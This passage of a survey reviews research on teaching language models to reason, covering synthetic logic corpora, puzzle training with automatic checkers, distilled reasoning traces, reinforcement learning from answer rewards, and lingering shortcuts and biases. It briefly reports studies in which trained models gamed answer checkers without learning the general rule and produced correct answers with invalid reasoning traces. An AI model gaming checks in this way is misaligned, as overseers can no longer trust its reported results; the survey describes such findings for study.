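Later theoretical work suggests that a model can also learn the right procedure by itself. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), small networks learned to follow a chain of links to its end. They trained only on problems that needed at most four steps, with a reward for the correct final answer, and then solved every test problem, including those with eleven steps. The paper's full title adds "but only with the right data". *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also finds that learning depends on the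 training data. Its task, deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, is much like following a chain of rules with one condition each. These results show that the paradox is not inevitable, but the problems are far simpler than ordinary arguments.

### Logic training for large models

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, took up both the diagnosis and the remedy of 2020 with much larger models. They trained two versions of Meta's LLaMA-3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 generated problems. The models had to write out the steps of each proof as well as the answer. Four principles guided the design of the problems:

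- The content should be arbitrary, so that a model cannot rely on what it knows. The program drew on about 100,000 words, while RuleTaker had used at most 100.
- Some premises should look sufficient but not be. If Ann is tall, and anyone who is both tall and kind is popular, it does not follow that Ann is popular.
- The proofs should use many rules of inference (about 50) and have one to eight steps.
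- The same logical relation should appear in many different wordings.

The second principle resembles a suggestion by Betz and colleagues. Their corpus contained only valid arguments, and they suggested that future training data should include conclusions that do not follow.

The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's average scores on five groups of tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained it on the RuleTaker problems.

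| Training | Logic | Mathematics | Programming | NLI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| RuleTaker problems | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| New problems | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 68.5 |

These gains are much broader than GPT-2's. The SNLI result was again unimpressive, at 82.6% before training and 82.3% after, but the model improved on the three other NLI tests. Training on another generated corpus, which had little variety, hardly raised any average except the one for programming, so extra training on logic problems is not enough by itself.

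To test the four principles, Morishita and colleagues trained the smaller model on versions of the corpus that each lacked one feature. Leaving out the misleading premises lowered the logic score from 52.2 to 49.9, and using only two rules of inference lowered it to 50.4. Reducing the vocabulary to 100 words left it at 52.2, although the researchers regard reasoning about unknown facts as the essence of logic. The models trained on the reduced versions all scored about two points lower on the "other" tests, possibly because their training differed in some other way.

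The researchers also had to prevent the invented facts from displacing real ones, so they used a training method that penalises large changes to the original parameters. Without it, the models did worse than before the logic training.

Morishita and colleagues knew of the paradox and therefore did not test the models on generated corpora like those used for training. A clue such as the number of rules is unlikely to help with programming or school mathematics, so the gains across many tasks are good evidence that the models learned something more general. But the researchers did not repeat the cross-test with two ways of generating the same problems, so their results do not show whether the models learned the rules of inference or a better approximation to them.

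### Logic before language

Betz and colleagues had also suggested giving a model logical arguments at the start of its training. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tried this with a small model of 254 million parameters. The model first learned to continue formal proofs written entirely in symbols and built from 247 rules of inference. The researchers then discarded the parts of the model that represented the symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

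The model's average accuracy on 17 tasks was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web text. It reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens. It also predicted ordinary text slightly better, whereas logic training after pretraining had made GPT-2 considerably worse at this. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar benefits for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters when abstract generated data made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training.

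The comparison somewhat favours early training on symbols, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model trained this way had reached 80%. The tasks also tested skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, not the validity of arguments. The study therefore shows that training on formal proofs can prepare a model to learn language, but not that it protects the model against fallacies.

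### Puzzles with automatic checkers

Since 2025, much of the work on generated logic has had models write their own solutions to puzzles instead of showing them good arguments. One program generates the puzzles and another checks the final answers. Reinforcement learning then makes solutions that end in a correct answer more likely. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) supplies more than 100 puzzle generators with such checkers.

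In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 35 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and ciphers, but left out eight for the smaller model because it could not learn them. The table compares the trained models with the versions that Qwen's developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. KOR-Bench tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and the last two columns are mathematics tests.

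| Model | KOR-Bench | BBEH | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 38.6% | 12.4% | 76.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 48.1% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instructions | 54.7% | 17.5% | 82.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 62.2% | 25.5% | 82.0% | 19.6% |

Puzzle training worked better for the larger model, while the smaller one did worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart on two of the four tests. The gains on BBEH also don't come entirely from transfer, because some of the puzzle types were taken from that test. The researchers made sure that no individual puzzle appeared in both, but in the paradox, BERT did very well on new problems of a familiar kind.

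More recent work tries to increase the variety of puzzles by having language models write the generators. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) reports a relative gain of 27% on BBEH for Qwen2.5-7B, which would be only about three percentage points if the model started from the 12.4% in the table. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expanded 400 families of puzzles to 953, and the resulting gains on KOR-Bench were concentrated in certain categories, such as logic.

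Greater variety makes any one clue less useful, but some clues are inherent to the puzzles. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains models on puzzles generated from logical formulas and makes the puzzles harder by adding conditions. An extra condition can only rule out solutions, so puzzles with more conditions are less likely to be solvable. Unless the developers balance the data, a model can use the number of conditions as a clue, just as it can use the number of rules. *SAT-RL* tests its models on a separate puzzle collection, which is a sensible precaution. Checkers can also create shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models trained with a checker sometimes satisfied it on logic tasks without finding the general rule.

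Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, made one of the few controlled comparisons of puzzle collections. They replaced a fifth of a three-billion-parameter model's training data with generated problems and used supervised training on short answers. Their own collection raised the score on DROP, a reading test, from 33.1 to 41.7. On LogiQA, where GPT-2 had gained nothing in 2020, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.8%. The SynLogic puzzles lowered the score on a set of algorithmic tasks from 43.6 to 41.6, though they might do better with reinforcement learning, which their developers designed them for.

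Sileo and colleagues also checked whether the generated problems were correct, and found serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks they examined and in nine SynLogic generators. One checker gave full marks for any non-blank answer, and one generator could print conditions that contradicted its own stored solution. They had also found and corrected subtle errors in their own generators.

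## Does training on curated reasoning traces cure the failures?

Developers train models more often on reasoning traces (the written steps that lead to an answer) for problems in mathematics, science and programming than on logic puzzles and generated arguments. Usually a strong teacher model writes the traces and a weaker student model learns to reproduce them, which researchers call distillation. Something like the remedy of 2020 has become standard practice, although developers now use it mainly to help models solve harder problems rather than to counteract human fallacies.

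### A thousand worked solutions

A student may need surprisingly few traces. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 difficult questions, and a Gemini model wrote a trace for each. They then reduced the collection in three steps:

1. For quality, they removed questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581.
2. For difficulty, they removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496.
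3. For diversity, they repeatedly picked a subject area at random and then a question from it, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 areas.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on these 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 processors. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, 30 competition problems for school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to find a mistake. This technique, called budget forcing, raised the score to 56.7%. Selecting 1,000 questions at random, or only for diversity or trace length, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average. Training on all 59,000 questions brought little extra benefit.

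AIME scores are imprecise because each problem is worth 3.3 points. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 16.7% for the same untrained model, or five correct answers instead of eight.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 817 problems, selected from tens of millions. They kept problems that strong reasoning models often failed, and looked for solutions that explained and checked each step. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME, while an earlier model fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data scored 6.5%. The two datasets differed in their solutions as well as their size, so this does not mean that a small dataset is better in itself.

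### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

A thousand examples seem too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge from pretraining, and that the examples show it how to use that knowledge in long reasoning. They point out that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice as much text as Llama 2 was trained on in total.

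Researchers cannot easily determine what a large model learns about reasoning from pretraining, because they cannot retrain it once for each document with that document left out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation called influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. The researchers applied them to two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, using 5 million pretraining documents and 80 questions, half of them factual and half mathematical.

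For factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the models' answers to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence their answers to others. Many contained a formula or code for calculating a slope. The models had apparently learned a procedure from many documents instead of retrieving a particular answer.

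This is good evidence that models don't merely repeat solutions they have seen. But Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, such as two-step arithmetic and simple equations, so we can learn little from the study about what causes reasoning errors. The results are also compatible with frequency effects, since a model could learn the formula for converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit as a procedure and still fail at a rarer calculation of the same difficulty.

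*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that passages exploring alternatives in a reasoning trace consistently helped, although earlier researchers had regarded them as overthinking. Difficult maths problems also improved performance on programming, and easy programming problems improved performance on maths.

### Reasoning data in pretraining

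If traces mostly draw out abilities a model gained in pretraining, they should help less when the pretraining text contained little reasoning. Improving that text could then help more. Microsoft's phi models, first released in 2023, are the best-known attempt to do this. Their developers selected web pages that resembled teaching material and used another language model to write textbook passages and exercises.

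Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the timing directly in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They trained four eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One received only general text, which already included mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers, taken from a small curated collection, a large varied one, or both. All four then went through the same fine-tuning on the curated collection. The table shows average accuracy, with harder tests in the last column.

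| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 26.6% |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning | – | 34.0% |
| Small and curated | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large and varied | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% |

After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model with both collections averaged 56.7% and the one with neither averaged 37.9%. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for pretraining without reasoning data. Their evidence is strong for the amounts of fine-tuning they tried, but doubling it may not have been enough for a fair comparison. The other models had been pretrained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, in the same question-and-answer format as many of the tests.

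The choice of fine-tuning data mattered more than its amount. The models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the curated collection and 31.5% after fine-tuning on the varied one. Doubling the varied data lowered one model's maths score from 28.4% to 23.5%.

However, "quality" may have meant little more than length. When Akter and colleagues kept only answers longer than 4,096 tokens from the varied collection, that model's maths score rose to 61.0%. The filter did not check whether the reasoning was correct.

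### Do the steps have to be right?

Muennighoff and colleagues also accepted traces with wrong answers because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of their 1,000 solutions correct.

Li and colleagues tested how much errors in training traces matter. They took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ, a reasoning model, damaged them in various ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version. They also fine-tuned it on an equal number of traces that had ended in wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests.

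| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar phrases removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

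Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The result for traces with wrong answers supports this, since most of the 3.2-point loss comes from three AIME problems. But a trace with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps.

The results for random digits have a simpler explanation than structure. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, each digit still has a 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37% probability of being correct, while each of the nine wrong digits has a probability of 7%. A model that learned these probabilities exactly and always chose the most likely digit would make no mistakes. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 10%, so the traces contain no information about which is correct. Content therefore matters, but a model can learn from noisy content if the errors are random and the correct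 version remains the most common.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and used traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* continues from the square with the lowest value of

distance travelled so far + estimated distance to the goal

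and its log records every square it considers. For the "swapped" training set, the researchers gave each maze the log from a different maze but kept its own correct path as the answer. The table shows how often the models found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Traces | Same kind of maze | New kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
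| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they usually did better. One possible reason is that any mistake in a trace misleads a model that relies on it, but not one that has learned to ignore it. Every training example still ended with the correct path, so the models had half a million correct answers to learn from. Few real reasoning datasets are like this, but Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model.

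Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a few traces were swapped, but recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn either to use a trace or to ignore it, but a mixture doesn't indicate which to do.

Consistency helps reconcile some of the findings about noisy data. Shuffled or inserted steps make it harder to predict what should follow, and mixed collections contain several incompatible styles of answer. Consistency can't explain why completely random digits ruined Li and colleagues' model, because those traces were consistently random. But unlike a swapped log, they also trained the model to write meaningless numbers where it had previously produced the right ones.

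Extra text alone does not seem to be enough. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) fine-tuned small models on attempts at Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, before training them further with reinforcement learning. Attempts with wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones if they showed habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. Longer text without these habits did not help. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to understand this by describing the tokens of a trace as storage for intermediate results, whose role in the computation need not match their meaning in English.

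Together these results weaken the idea that a model learns to reason by imitating sound arguments. They don't show that errors are harmless in general, because all these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and the models either were trained on many examples or had already learned the relevant mathematics.

### What passes from teacher to student

Training on many traces can average out a teacher's random errors, but not its habitual ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured how often models endorsed stereotypes in response to harmless prompts. The rate was 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 10.5% for students of a reasoning teacher. The students also did worse on harmless questions about ethics (52.5% compared with 59.1%), though they became better at protecting privacy. The paper suggests that students can inherit or amplify a teacher's biases, but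 fine-tuning on reasoning could also have weakened the effect of the students' earlier training against stereotypes, even if the traces were unbiased.

Even a correct trace from an unbiased teacher may not suit a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this by giving the student part of a correct solution to continue. If the student rarely reaches the right answer from there, the solution is probably too difficult for it to use.

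Long traces make the problem worse, because small deviations accumulate. If a student has a 99% chance of following the teacher at each step, its chance of never deviating over 300 steps is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After the first deviation, it has to continue from a situation its training may not have covered. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore has the teacher write several solutions and uses the student's probabilities to choose among them.

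Models can also copy a good example superficially. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a prompt contained a worked solution for arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers with the smallest possible difference, followed by a problem about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits. The model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups with equal sums, although the new problem required something else. The example was in the prompt rather than the training data, but the mistake resembles the recitation of famous puzzles.

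### Keeping traces that reach the right answer

A model can also learn from traces it writes itself. In STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes a trace for each question and trains on those that end in the right answer. The process then repeats, without anyone having to write or judge the reasoning.

Filtering traces by their final answer also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses right on 15% of all questions, so 15 of every 55 traces the filter keeps, or 27%, contain no valid argument. If the options contain an artifact, a model that exploits it will guess right more often, and the filter will keep even more of these traces.

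DeepSeek used similar filtering for its reasoning model R1. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version wrote many candidate answers, and DeepSeek mixed the best ones with other material to make about 800,000 training samples. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from R1, compared with 50.0% for their own model, which was trained on 1,000. The two models also had different teachers, but more data may still help after the first thousand examples.

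### Rewarding answers instead of showing examples

Reinforcement learning can do without example traces altogether. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, straight from a pretrained model. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions, and a program gave each a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The steps themselves earned nothing. Training then made a solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

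advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and only correctness counts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions became longer, and it began to check its work and try other methods without fine-tuning examples of either behavior. DeepSeek avoided human traces partly because it believed they would introduce cognitive biases and limit the model to human methods. This is almost the reverse of the 2020 remedy, though the diagnosis is similar. DeepSeek did not test whether R1-Zero had fewer biases, and its pretraining text still contained plenty of human reasoning. For the final R1, DeepSeek began training with several thousand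 example traces because R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, doubted that this training teaches new reasoning. They compared models before and after it with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

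1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 50%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would still solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several models and tests. On one maths test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the same model after reinforcement learning, when each had 128 attempts per problem. They conclude that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely but did not add new ones, while distillation from a stronger teacher could.

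*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts lucky guesses. When it required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, the trained models did better than the pretrained ones at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems on one test. For 24 of the 25 problems the pretrained model solved, at least one solution used correct reasoning. This check covered few problems, but it makes it unlikely that luck explains all of their results.

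The limit may come from the choice of training problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they receive the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training therefore cannot teach a model to solve problems completely beyond it, but that added structure, such as a suitable sequence of problems, can.

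Scores can rise even when the rewards have nothing to do with reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies training with random or deliberately incorrect rewards and attributes the gains to the model recalling test answers it had memorised in pretraining.

Memorised answers can't explain the best results of late 2026. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (5 October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard conjectures in theoretical computer science. The first implied that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero grows essentially with the square of the list's length. The second implied that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all points in a network grows essentially with the cube of the number of points. The new algorithms lower these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote that month,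 in a note on the write-up, that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Models can therefore produce new and important mathematics, though we can't tell from one success which part of their training made it possible. This ability also doesn't guarantee reliability on simple questions, since commercial models of 2026 still often repeated the original answer when a question was negated.

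### Fewer shortcuts or only higher scores?

Reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts as effectively as ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. They found serious shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a model could answer 95% of the questions correctly just by naming the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene.

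They trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts, and tested it on both.

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, without written reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

After training on ExploreToM, the model did much better on similar questions and worse on Hi-ToM, whichever of the three methods was used. Hi-ToM is an odd choice of test, because a model could also do well on it with a shortcut. But the results show that what the model learned from ExploreToM did not carry over to Hi-ToM.

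Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts in the OpenToM dataset. On it, reinforcement learning with written reasoning scored 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for fine-tuning and 78.7% for reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not remove the need for datasets without artifacts.

It also does not ensure that a model's written reasoning is sound. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave further training of this kind to the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with loops, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by checking whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding a reward for clear and relevant reasoning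 improved the traces without lowering accuracy. Longer reasoning does not solve the problem either. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found that models exploited weaknesses in an answer checker more often when tasks were more complex and when they used more computation before answering.

The evidence on cognitive biases is mixed. Written reasoning reduced the content effect in most of the Qwen and Gemma models in an earlier comparison, but training a model to reason does not always remove it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic and plausibility agreed with accuracy where they conflicted. The difference was 0.8 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 28.0 for the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion after contrary evidence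 and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, though extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

Kraishan compared reasoning models in four model families with similar non-reasoning models, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families, but the average difference was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. Instructing models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, though five are too few to be confident.

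A likely reason for the mixed results is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with answers that a program can check. It gives a model practice in finding a proof or a correct number, but little in estimating a budget or comparing two essays. Studies of models as judges partly support this explanation. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted bias better than other models on factual questions, but remained susceptible to majority opinion, appeals to authority and the order of the answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) was more favourable, finding that such judges were more consistent with reasoning switched on for every bias it tested, including a preference for longer answers.

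*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* also found that adding a phrase such as "wait, let me think" to an answer significantly changed the models' judgements of it. Reasoning traces themselves may encourage this bias. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing such phrases from the training traces made little difference to how well a model solved problems.
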